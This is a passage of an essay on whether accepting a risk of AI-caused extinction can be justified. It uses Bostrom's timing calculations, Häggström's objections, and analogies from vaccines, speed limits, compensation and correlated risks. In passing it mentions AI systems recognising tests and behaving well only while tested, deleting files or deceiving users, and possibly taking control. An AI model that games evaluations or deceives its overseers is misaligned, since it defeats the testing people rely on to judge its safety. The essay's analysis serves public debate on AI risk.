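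His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Someone who faced that risk every year, without ever ageing, would live for 1 / 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

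(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97.1 percent

The argument also holds for a much smaller benefit. If success gave the average person 60 years instead of 1,400, life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, so that each year counted double, the limit would be 67 percent. The 10 percent risk in earlier examples is well below all these limits, so on Bostrom's assumptions AI passes the own-benefit test for the average person.

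The average conceals large differences, as it did with the AstraZeneca vaccine. In general the limit is 1 − L/S, where L is the number of years a person has left without superintelligence and S is the number they would have after a successful launch. Applying this formula to different ages gives:

| Years left without superintelligence | Limit if success adds 20 years | Limit if success means 1,400 years |
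|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% |

If success means 1,400 years of life, age hardly affects how much risk is worth accepting, because everyone would gain so much. If it adds 20 years, a young adult should refuse any risk of death above 25 percent, while someone with five years left should accept up to 80 percent. The 20 years would multiply the older person's remaining time by five but lengthen the younger person's by only a third.

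Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people do. He adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want it earlier still. One objection is that death matters less after a full life of about seventy years. Bostrom replies that extra years now seem less valuable in old age largely because they tend to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Many old people value those years highly even so. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

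### Trials and choices

Doctors can usually tell a patient how often an operation has killed other people. Trials tested the AstraZeneca vaccine on thousands of volunteers before its general release. They were too small to reveal a clot that affects one or two people in 100,000, but doctors noticed it afterwards and the authorities changed their advice. In Bostrom's calculation, the first launch of superintelligence either succeeds or kills everyone, so nobody can estimate the death rate from earlier launches.

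Researchers could still test a system before releasing it, and Bostrom models how much this would help. He begins with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 percent to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing extinction, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time. If a system passes once, its average risk falls to about 20 percent, even if nobody has made it safer. A second pass lowers the average to about 12 percent.

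These tests can expose a terrible system, but Bostrom says they usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In his eight scenarios, the average risk at launch is still between 4 and 21 percent with testing, and testing never lowers it by more than four percentage points. He chose infrequent and not very sensitive tests, so better ones might reduce the risk more. But AI testing has a problem that vaccine trials don't, because a system that can recognise a test may behave well only until the test is over. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), cites growing evidence that existing systems are beginning to recognise tests.

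Patients also choose for themselves. A nervous 25-year-old could decline the AstraZeneca vaccine while her grandmother accepted it. But if superintelligence might kill everyone, the grandmother can't accept the risk without imposing it on her granddaughter. Suppose that the risk is 30 percent and success adds 20 years. A person with 60 years left loses four years on average, and one with five years left gains 12.5:

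0.7 × 80 − 60 = −4

0.7 × 25 − 5 = 12.5

On the strict ex ante view, the older person's complaint prevails, because it is about three times as strong against forgoing the launch as the younger person's is against going ahead. The younger person's complaint is stronger only when the risk exceeds about 38 percent. But the strength of the older person's complaint doesn't amount to consent from the younger person, who is still subjected to the launch against her interests, and a doctor may not operate on one patient because another would benefit more.

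One critic complained that Bostrom's argument treats humanity as a patient whose preferences have no place in the decision. Bostrom replied, in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that a patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still analyse the operation to inform that choice. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the calculation alone can't determine who should decide for eight billion people with different prospects.

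### How long to wait for a safer operation

A patient who doesn't need surgery today may do better to wait for a safer technique. People in their thirties faced a similar choice in May 2021, when they could wait for another vaccine, but not for too long. Bostrom likewise asks how long to delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction, but some people who would have had a chance of a very long life die before the launch.

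Let m be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and let k be the rate after success, 1/1,400. Let p be the risk of extinction if the launch takes place today. If research reduces that risk steadily at rate r, it will be p × e^(−rt) after t years. A person's expected years of life are then

(1 − e^(−mt)) / m + e^(−mt) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) / k

The part before the plus sign is the average number of years lived before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is greatest if the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

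(m − k) / (m + r)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should take place when the risk falls to 18.6 percent. Near that level, the gain and loss from waiting are almost equal. At a risk of 20 percent, another year of research would remove about two percentage points. The average person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, but would have had only an 80 percent chance of surviving the launch anyway, so the loss is also about two points.

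The best delay depends heavily on how fast research makes AI safer:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting lowers the risk so little that launching at once is best in the model, even at a risk of 50 percent. When research is very fast, a short delay is enough. Waiting many years is best when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed.

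Delay also benefits some people more than others. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a person with 60 years left to live should wait about four years when the risk starts at 20 percent and almost 13 years when it starts at 50 percent. A person with five years left should want an immediate launch in both cases. Patients with such different preferences would normally have their operations on different days, but an AI launch would happen on the same day for everyone.

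Bostrom then allows for people who care less about the distant future or who value each additional year less than the one before. Both changes make longer delays more attractive in many cases. He also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system powerful enough to launch, because researchers can study that system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, then 25 percent a year for a year, then 5 percent a year for five years. With a starting risk of either 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen by about half.

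He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They should reach the necessary ability quickly, then be ready to pause before using it fully, when a pause can do the most good. His advice holds even if the remaining risk is large by ordinary standards. In the scenario just described, the launch would go ahead at a risk of about 10 percent if the risk had started at 20 percent, and about 26 percent if it had started at 50.

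A reader who reprogrammed Bostrom's basic model found that the recommended delay grows greatly if people accept a somewhat shorter life expectancy. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months and life expectancy is about 1,120 years. People who would give up a tenth of that for future generations could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years. The risk of extinction would then be about 6 percent, compared with almost 19 percent after eight months. On Bostrom's own assumptions, then, a long delay reduces the life expectancy of people alive today much less than the precise answer of eight months might suggest.

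### A thousand years that nobody has tested

The Winton Centre assumed that the AstraZeneca vaccine would prevent 80 percent of intensive-care admissions, and infection data had already shown that Covid-19 vaccines substantially reduced severe illness. Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. In the online discussion, Bostrom says he picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at quite high levels of risk.

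Adding doubt about the benefit changes the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose that after a successful launch there is only a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years, and otherwise people live the usual 40. The average is then 176 years, and the launch still raises life expectancy at any risk up to 77 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of 1,400 years gives a limit of 25 percent:

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6

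1 − 40 / 53.6 = 25 percent

This is a reason to distrust the argument, though some readers will also take it as evidence of its strength. The argument lets an unlikely benefit justify almost any danger if the benefit is large enough. Häggström was reluctant to forbid something because of a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous loss, and the same caution should apply to a small chance of an enormous gain.

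The calculation also assumes that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much to a person as 40 years. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die immediately, and he adjusts his later models for this. His preferred adjustment is fairly mild. Without his other refinements, it would lower the limit from 97 percent to about 93 percent. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would refuse any risk above 50 percent, and someone who thought them 25 percent better would refuse any risk above 20 percent.

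Another uncertainty is what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. A patient would not have a dangerous operation if a pill was likely to work nearly as well. If ordinary research would give people the same 20 extra years, a launch that adds only those years gains them nothing and isn't worth any risk. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify longer delays, and he models a large fall in death rates before the launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, though his threshold depends on it. AI well short of superintelligence might help bring it about, giving people some of the benefit without the launch.

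People who survived a launch might not all receive the benefits either. Bostrom's basic model gives everyone the same longer life, and he leaves most questions about who would get what to other work. One commenter suggested that a few people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation omits outcomes worse than death, and including them would lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

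### Häggström's reply

Häggström, who calls Bostrom one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, finds the argument reckless. He complains that Bostrom considers only people alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many others to care about the vast number who might live in the future. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever someone objects to them. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the disaster might happen before they publish the rest.

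Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would react with something close to disbelief rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He has no survey to support this, and people's answers might change if they were seriously ill. But many people care about their grandchildren or about humanity's survival, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out. Imposing the gamble on them because they are supposedly confused about their own interests would be paternalism, which he rejects when the stakes are so high.

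Häggström again proposes informed consent as the remedy, and now says it should come from at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He considers it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A majority vote would still differ from a patient's consent, since the minority would undergo the operation too. But supporters would at least have to persuade people with 60 years left to live as well as those with five.

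When other readers made similar criticisms, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse, overall, the view that only the interests of existing people matter. He considers it one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to work out each part separately, as he did in earlier papers that concentrated on the long-term future. He also argues that governments come closer to serving only their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because some people would delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake and others would hurry it for their parents'.

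That answer works only for relatives who are already alive. A wish for humanity to continue has no equivalent on the other side, and in the reader's calculation even a modest concern for future generations can lengthen the best delay from months to years. Bostrom himself writes that if people could somehow become safe, both individually and as a civilisation, even the interests of those alive today would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

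He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One reason is that a badly designed pause could make matters worse. It might come too early to be useful, push research into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. It might also prolong the world's exposure to other dangers that superintelligence could help to prevent, such as engineered diseases. He finds one option relatively attractive, which is for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

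But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, while many of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year. A company that followed his advice to hurry could therefore reach the point where he recommends slowing down and have no time to do so. Patients don't normally agree to an operation knowing that the surgeon may have to start before the safety checks are finished because another surgeon is about to begin.

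## Speed limits: a shared practice that can be corrected

Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints a passage from a book by Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, about a question he used to ask his first-year students. An evil deity offers their country any gift that would make life more pleasant, as long as the gift doesn't save lives. In return, the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how this gift differed from the car, which he said killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

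Cars also save some lives, for instance by getting people to hospital. Calabresi at first specified that the gift could not save lives, but he later dropped that condition. Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, describes the conflict Calabresi saw in accident law, which treats life as beyond price yet trades lives for things as ordinary as convenience. Economists tend to find this less troubling. Autor (2004), in *Safety Regulation and Value of a Statistical Life*, tells students that people give up time, money and adventure for safety, so a society can have too much safety.

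### Deaths for convenience

The philosopher Alastair Norcross uses speed limits to defend consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their outcomes. Critics object that consequentialists must allow killing an innocent person if this would cure enough mild headaches. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) accepts that they must, but argues that most people already accept something similar. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government has a duty to impose one. Anyone who thinks it does must then consider a limit of 40 or 30, or a ban on private cars.

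Norcross looks for a difference that would make the headache trade wrong and the speed limit acceptable, and he rejects two candidates. The first is that nobody knows who will die on the roads. But if a governor dropped a hydrogen bomb on New York to kill the last few survivors of an accident, not knowing their names would not excuse him. The second is that there may be no fact about which deaths a higher limit caused. Norcross imagines two prisoners who are about to be executed by gas when a president arranges for a computer to spare one of them at random. His deputy unplugs the computer, and both die. Nobody can say which prisoner the deputy killed, but he is responsible for an extra death.

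People endangered by fast roads may not have agreed to the risk. Only about 39 percent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, speed limits were not an issue in the campaign, and children can't vote. Some victims, such as pedestrians and people who died from the extra exhaust, never benefited from fast roads. Even adults who choose to drive may have no other way to reach a shop or a doctor.

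The last possible difference is that a government lets road users die without intending it, whereas the headache trade requires an intentional killing. Norcross replies that this would matter only if intentionally killing one person were worse than letting any number of people die. He imagines a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth unless Jane shoots a man named Dick. Shooting Dick can't be worse than letting everyone die, including Dick. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *24.231 Ethics* (2009) suggest a compromise in which killing is vastly, but not infinitely, worse than letting die. The number of headaches that would have to be prevented to justify a killing would then be too large for anyone's intuitions to be reliable.

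The philosopher Michael Ridge disputed Norcross's argument, and Norcross replied in *Speed Limits, Human Lives, and Convenience* (1998). One weakness in the original argument is that Norcross tests most of the differences separately, when several together might justify a practice that none could justify alone. Suppose everyone with a headache knowingly takes a pill that cures it but has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them. Few people would object, even if so many took the pill that somebody was likely to die. The people at risk know about the risk, agree to it and expect to benefit from the pill. Driving has these features for many adults, though not for everyone it kills.

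### Small risks, taken many times

The example of the pill raises a problem for people who refuse to trade a life for headaches. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) summarises an argument by Norcross, who imagines five million people with day-long headaches each driving to a pharmacy, at a one-in-a-million risk of death. He thinks this is better than leaving the headaches untreated. He also thinks one certain death is better than those five million risks, which would kill five people on average, with a less than 1 percent chance that nobody dies. He concludes that one death is better than five million headaches.

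Many opponents of aggregation reject such arguments because they deny that morality is about ranking outcomes. Dougherty tries to raise the same difficulty using only beliefs about what people may do. Most of us think it is wrong to cure many people's headaches instead of saving a life. Most of us also think it is fine to expose someone to a tiny risk of death for a small benefit to that same person, as when we drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway. Dougherty argues that these beliefs are inconsistent.

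He imagines a patient who has swallowed poison and has a headache. One antidote will certainly save her but leave the headache. Another will cure both, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing and she dies. If the risk is small enough, you may give her the second antidote. The next day you find another patient in the same condition, and then another. Each patient faces the same odds as the first, so it seems that you may give the riskier antidote to all of them. With ten billion patients, the chance of at least one death is

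1 − e^(−10) = 99.995 percent

and you should expect about ten deaths in exchange for almost ten billion cured headaches. If you may do that, it is hard to see why you may not let one person die in order to cure a billion headaches.

An obvious response is that we may take a tiny risk once but not billions of times. Dougherty compares this to leaving home unsure whether you turned off the gas. Whether you should go back today depends on today's risk and inconvenience, not on how often you have failed to check before. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that this argument confuses permission to do each of several things with permission to do all of them. For example, someone who has promised to leave at least one of two cakes may eat either, but not both.

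This reply is more useful to drivers than to governments. Lazar observes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that a person may justifiably drive to a shop for popcorn and chocolate, although enough such trips are sure to kill someone. Each driver decides about one trip at a time, but a government that sets a speed limit decides about billions at once, so it can't treat the deaths as the unforeseen result of many separate choices.

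Dougherty does not say which belief we should give up, but he rejects the ex ante view as a way of keeping both. Suppose a billion people have been poisoned, and you have made one dose too few of an antidote that also cures headaches. The ex ante view would allow you to distribute the doses by roulette wheel. Everyone would have excellent odds of surviving, but you would know from the start that one person would die for the sake of curing other people's headaches.

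His argument also requires the risks to be independent, and he shows how it fails when they are not. In his example, children on a sinking ship can board a slow, safe lifeboat or a fast one that will spare them a miserable day at sea. The fast boat has a one-in-100-million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and each additional child doubles that chance. With three children it is one in 25 million, and with twenty it is about one in 190. It may be acceptable for the first child to board but not for the twentieth, who also endangers the other nineteen. AI development may be more like this boat than a series of antidotes, since each new company can increase the pressure on the others to hurry, and everyone shares the risk.

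### What higher limits cost

The United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel. In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise it to 65 on rural interstate highways but not on urban ones. The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), compared rural interstates in the states that raised the limit with other roads and with states that kept the old limit. Average speeds rose by only two or three miles per hour, but the fatality rate rose by about 35 percent. In the 21 states with complete data, travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

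That is about 14 years, counting nights as well as days. A person with forty years left to live loses around 350,000 hours by dying, so travellers lost nearly three times as much time as they gained. This comparison favours the higher limit, because it treats an hour less in the car as equal to an extra hour of life. If everyone on these roads shared the risks and the time savings equally, the change failed the own-benefit test for the average traveller, so raising a speed limit can leave even the people who wanted it worse off.

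Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued the time saved at the average wage, which came to $1.54 million per death in 1997 prices, or about $3 million today. American regulators now commonly spend up to $10 million to prevent a death.

Faster travel may still save lives as well as time. In *Trading Lives*, Fair replies to Norcross that time is worth money and that poorer societies have more deaths from illness and accidents, so wasting enough time must kill people. If so, we can justify a speed limit by comparing lives with lives. Fair cites one estimate, by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, that every $7.5 million of cost leads to one death. At that rate, the $1.54 million worth of time saved for each death the 1987 change caused would prevent only about a fifth of a death. Fair doubts that drivers in Texas saved enough time to justify the 40 extra deaths a month that a newspaper reported after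 the state raised its limits in the 1990s. His argument works better against a national limit of 35 miles per hour, which would add far more travel time.

In 1995 Congress abolished the national speed limit. Morris (2011) reports an estimate by Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter that the repeal caused 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005. That is over 1,100 deaths a year, slightly more than Calabresi's deity demanded. The country accepted them mainly for faster journeys.

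Vox describes a study that compared whole states and reached a different conclusion, but seat belts, airbags and a decline in drunk driving were reducing deaths at the same time, which made the effect of speed hard to isolate. Comparing similar roads helps control for those trends. After the 1987 change, the rate of fatal crashes on Washington State's rural highways rose sharply compared with the rate on its urban highways, where the limit had stayed the same.

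In September 2023 the Welsh government instead lowered the default limit in built-up areas from 30 miles per hour to 20. Police recorded about a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads in the year after the change than in the year before it. A comparison of two years can't prove that the new limit caused the whole fall, since traffic and weather also vary. Nearly half a million people signed a petition against the change, and in 2024 the government made it easier for councils to return some roads to 30.

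These trades benefit many people for each person killed. The United States had about 200 million licensed drivers in the years after 1995, so around 175,000 people could drive faster for a year for each additional death. With a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI, only nine people could expect to benefit for each expected death. Even someone who accepts Norcross's argument that small conveniences can outweigh a death would need much larger benefits per person to justify AI at that level of risk.

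### Who creates the danger and who faces it

Most adults endangered by fast traffic also drive, or rely on other people who do, so driving is a good example of the fair exchange of risks that Hansson requires. Drivers can also reduce their own danger by slowing down, buying a safer car or avoiding a bad road. Governments limit what drivers may do to each other. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) points out that governments have often required measures that reliably make crashes less harmful, such as seat belts and airbags, and have banned dangerous behaviour such as drunk driving.

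The exchange is less fair to people outside the cars. A child walking to school faces danger from drivers but poses almost none to them. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reports that deaths involving speeding are most common on urban roads other than interstates, and that drivers tend to want higher limits on these roads. A vote among drivers would therefore be a poor way to set the limit on a street full of pedestrians. The case for 20 mph limits in places like Welsh towns rests partly on this imbalance.

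Many people use AI, and in that respect it is more like driving than like a factory that serves distant customers. But using a chatbot doesn't endanger the neighbours the way driving past their house does. Users contribute to the risk of extinction mainly by paying companies that develop more powerful systems, and one subscription makes very little difference.

A few companies make the important decisions about AI, so users are more like passengers on a bus whose driver has chosen the speed. Many may be glad to arrive early, but that doesn't mean they have exchanged risks with the driver as equals.

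### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

In most countries drivers must carry insurance, so that the people they injure can recover medical costs and lost earnings. Endörfer (2025) asks whether contractualists can explain why victims of useful but risky activities have a claim to such payments, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. His main example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts over a lifetime. A piece of debris hits Jeb, and he loses his left arm.

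Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Society could pay that amount to each person who is hit, or it could pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. Before the accident, both arrangements are worth the same to each person:

0.000001 × $500,000 = $0.50

On the ex ante view, someone who judges by the average has no reason to object to the advance payment. If society offers a dollar instead of 50 cents, they should prefer it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to refuse Jeb further help after he loses his arm on the grounds that he has already had his dollar.

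A defender of the ex ante view could answer that everyone has a duty to help an injured person, whatever that person agreed to earlier. Endörfer replies that this duty may require only emergency care, which would leave Jeb much worse off than before the injury. If the duty required full compensation for the injury, the ex post view could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose one of its main advantages.

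Another answer is that most people would rather have insurance than a dollar. Endörfer replies that they would still take the cash if the sum were large enough, for example $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten or so who are injured would cost about $5 million. If 300 million air travellers shared the bill, each would pay more than $300 for the advance payments but less than two cents for the compensation. The travellers could reasonably object to paying that much more, which is a reason, on the ex ante view, to favour compensation after all. But if people would accept $5 in advance, each traveller would pay only about 17 cents, and that reason almost disappears. The ex ante view can therefore explain Jeb's claim in some cases, but only indirectly, through what the alternatives would cost other people.

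The ex post view explains it more simply. Jeb has a strong complaint because he lost an arm, and the money weakens that complaint. Full compensation can make air travel acceptable even to a strict ex post contractualist, although Endörfer doesn't think compensation can excuse everything. Someone who fired at strangers' legs with a revolver loaded in five of its six chambers would wrong them even if he paid for their injuries.

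Endörfer's solution does not extend to fatal accidents, because no payment can compensate a dead person. He would still allow ambulances to speed if they saved more people than they killed. For activities that offer the living only minor benefits, he accepts the demanding conclusion that perhaps we should not set speed limits that are almost certain to cause deaths.

Vaccine injury schemes show both the value of compensation and its limits. The United States funds its scheme for routine vaccines by taxing each dose 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. The scheme has collected more than it has paid out, so on average families would do at least as well financially without it. But hardly anyone would think it fair to deny payment to a child whom a vaccine had paralysed. The case for paying is especially strong when the child had the vaccine partly to protect others, as with rubella.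 Even so, compensation can fall well short of the harm. Britain's scheme offered a single payment of £120,000 for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines, and surviving claimants had to show that the vaccine had left them at least 60 percent disabled.

AI companies could compensate people for many ordinary harms, such as financial losses from a faulty system, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The threat of lawsuits also gives drivers and manufacturers a reason to be careful, but it is useless against a disaster that would destroy the courts.

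The remaining option is to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. If we value one expected death at $10 million, as American regulators do, a 10 percent risk of extinction would require paying every person on Earth $1 million. The total would be $8,000 trillion, or around 70 years of the world's economic output. Using lower values for poorer countries would reduce this figure, but people usually demand disproportionately more to accept a large risk than a tiny one, which would raise it. For a one-in-a-million risk, the payment would be only $10 per person, which very rich companies might be able to afford. Even then, Endörfer's distinction between being paid for a risk and being compensated for a death would matter.

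### Learning before the worst happens

Governments can correct speed limits because road deaths are frequent enough to show when a limit is causing harm. If a set of roads normally has 100 deaths a year, chance will typically move the total up or down by about ten. An increase to 135 after a new limit would therefore stand out within a year, and the government could restore the old limit. This would come too late for the people who had already died, but the evidence from their deaths would help protect others.

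Evidence of harm does not guarantee a correction. Congress abolished the national limit in 1995, although researchers had already linked the higher limits of 1987 to additional deaths. Drivers can also accept a danger they know about. A survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that most American drivers recognise that excessive speed makes crashes more likely and more severe, yet speeding remains common and socially acceptable. Many judge a suitable speed partly by the speed of the traffic around them.

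Developers can also learn from smaller AI failures. If a system deletes a company's files or deceives its users, developers can investigate the cause and change how they train the next one. OpenAI and other supporters of gradual deployment cite this as a reason to release increasingly capable systems in steps, so that people can find problems while the stakes are fairly low. On this argument, humanity may have to avoid extinction on its first try, but it will have had many chances to practise on smaller problems by then.

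This is a serious reply, but it depends on how much early failures reveal about later ones. Nobody has to crash at 100 miles per hour to learn that it is dangerous, because a car's energy increases with the square of its speed. A car travelling at 65 has 40 percent more energy than one at 55, and engineers can do the same calculation for any speed. There is no comparable formula for AI. If a system is too weak to take control of anything important, developers can't observe what it would do if it were strong enough, so fixing its mistakes may not remove the worst danger.

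A simple model makes the conditions clearer. Suppose that warning failures are w times as common as fatal ones, and that after each warning people have a probability f of removing the danger for good. If development continues until either people remove the danger or it kills everyone, the chance of extinction is

1 / (1 + wf)

| Warnings for each fatal failure | Every warning leads to a lasting solution | Half do | One in ten does |
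|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 71% |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for AI. They show that gradual deployment can greatly reduce the danger if warnings are common and people respond to them properly. If warnings are rare, even a perfect response leaves a large risk, because the first serious failure might be the fatal one. If developers only patch the visible fault each time, a long series of warnings may do little good. Slower deployment helps mainly by increasing f, because it gives people more time to understand each failure before they release a stronger system.

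The competition that pushes AI companies to hurry also makes them less likely to slow down after a warning. A binding rule could remove some of that pressure, but how widely it applies matters more for AI than for roads. Wales could lower its default speed limit while England kept its default at 30 mph, and pedestrians in Welsh towns would still benefit. If one country slowed its AI companies while others carried on, its people would still be exposed to whatever the others built.

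## Scattered deaths compared with everyone dying together

Road deaths are scattered over millions of journeys, whereas AI could kill everyone at once. To see whether that difference alone makes the risk from AI worse, we have to compare risks with equal expected deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which three environmental problems each have 200 expected deaths. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and the last is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the one-in-a-million problem because he thinks losing 200 million people would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200.

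### Three people and three outcomes

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, uses a much smaller example to work out what such a preference depends on. Three people eat a raw food, such as unpasteurised milk, that may be contaminated. There are three equally likely outcomes, and each person either stays healthy (1) or dies (0). If the risk is correlated, one outcome kills all three people and the others kill nobody. If it is scattered, every outcome kills exactly one:

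| | Correlated: outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Scattered: outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either way, each person has a one-in-three chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. Average well-being is 2/3 in both cases, so a utilitarian has no preference between them.

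To represent other attitudes, Bovens uses a measure that penalises differences. It averages the square roots of a set of numbers and squares the result. For 16 and 4, the ordinary average is 10, but the measure gives

((√16 + √4) / 2)² = 9

There is no penalty if the numbers are all the same, so the ranking of the two risks depends on which differences we want to penalise.

Someone who wants to avoid a catastrophe cares about how much worse one outcome is than another. They first average the three people's well-being within each outcome, then apply the measure to those averages. For the correlated risk the averages are 0, 1 and 1, which gives

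((√0 + √1 + √1) / 3)² = 4/9

For the scattered risk every outcome averages 2/3, so the score is 2/3 and the scattered risk is better.

Someone who wants to avoid some people losing while others gain cares about differences within an outcome, so they apply the measure to each outcome first and then average the results. Under the correlated risk everyone fares the same in each outcome, so the outcomes score 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. Under the scattered risk each outcome contains one death and two healthy people and scores 4/9, so the two risks have swapped scores.

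Bovens also considers a risk that falls entirely on one known person, and two concerns about people's prospects. His method gives these scores:

| Aim | Correlated risk | Scattered risk | One known person dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a catastrophe | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Avoid unequal outcomes | 2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Avoid unequal chances of death | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Avoid exposing people to uncertainty | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |

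The correlated risk and the scattered one rank equally under each of the last two aims, because each person's prospects are the same in both cases. The last aim also favours condemning one known person over exposing all three to a risk, a preference that Bovens thinks may seem ludicrous in food safety.

If someone wants to avoid both catastrophes and unequal outcomes, and penalises them equally, the correlated and scattered risks each score 4/9. If they penalise one more heavily, they will prefer the risk that avoids it. Bovens suggests that avoiding catastrophe may matter more when the worst outcome is death, and avoiding inequality may matter more when it is a ruinous medical bill.

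The same calculation works for eight billion people. If the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone scores 0.9², or 0.81, while an AI that is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity scores 0.9. These scores fall short of a perfect 1 by 0.19 and 0.10, so correlation makes the danger 1.9 times as bad. Bovens's formula also allows stronger aversion to catastrophe, which raises this multiple. Beyond a certain strength, however, any chance of everyone dying, however small, scores zero, the same as certain extinction, so the formula can no longer compare such risks.

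People can dislike correlated risks even when nobody's life depends on a single outcome. In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens describes donors choosing between a programme that treats children for worms and a charity with many kinds of projects. The deworming programme may do more good on average, but if the treatment has little effect in one country, it may well have little effect in others. Some donors would accept a lower average to be sure of doing some good.

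### When nobody survives at another's expense

With the scattered risk, one of the three people always dies while the other two enjoy the milk. The victim would have lived if everyone had accepted the cost of making the milk safe, and so can complain that the others benefited from a risk that proved fatal to someone else. With the correlated risk, nobody who dies can make this complaint, because no survivor gained from the same milk.

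This doesn't mean it would be fairer to kill the survivors of an accident. On Bovens's measure, an outcome with one survivor out of three scores 1/9, and killing that survivor would lower the score to zero. The correlated risk does well on fairness because of the two outcomes in which nobody dies.

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, imagine four passengers on a sinking boat whose lifeboat is designed for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that two passengers certainly die, or let all four board, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and they all drown. Each passenger has a 50 percent chance of survival either way. A skipper who most wants to avoid losing everyone should draw lots, while one who thinks it fairer for people to share a fate should let them all board.

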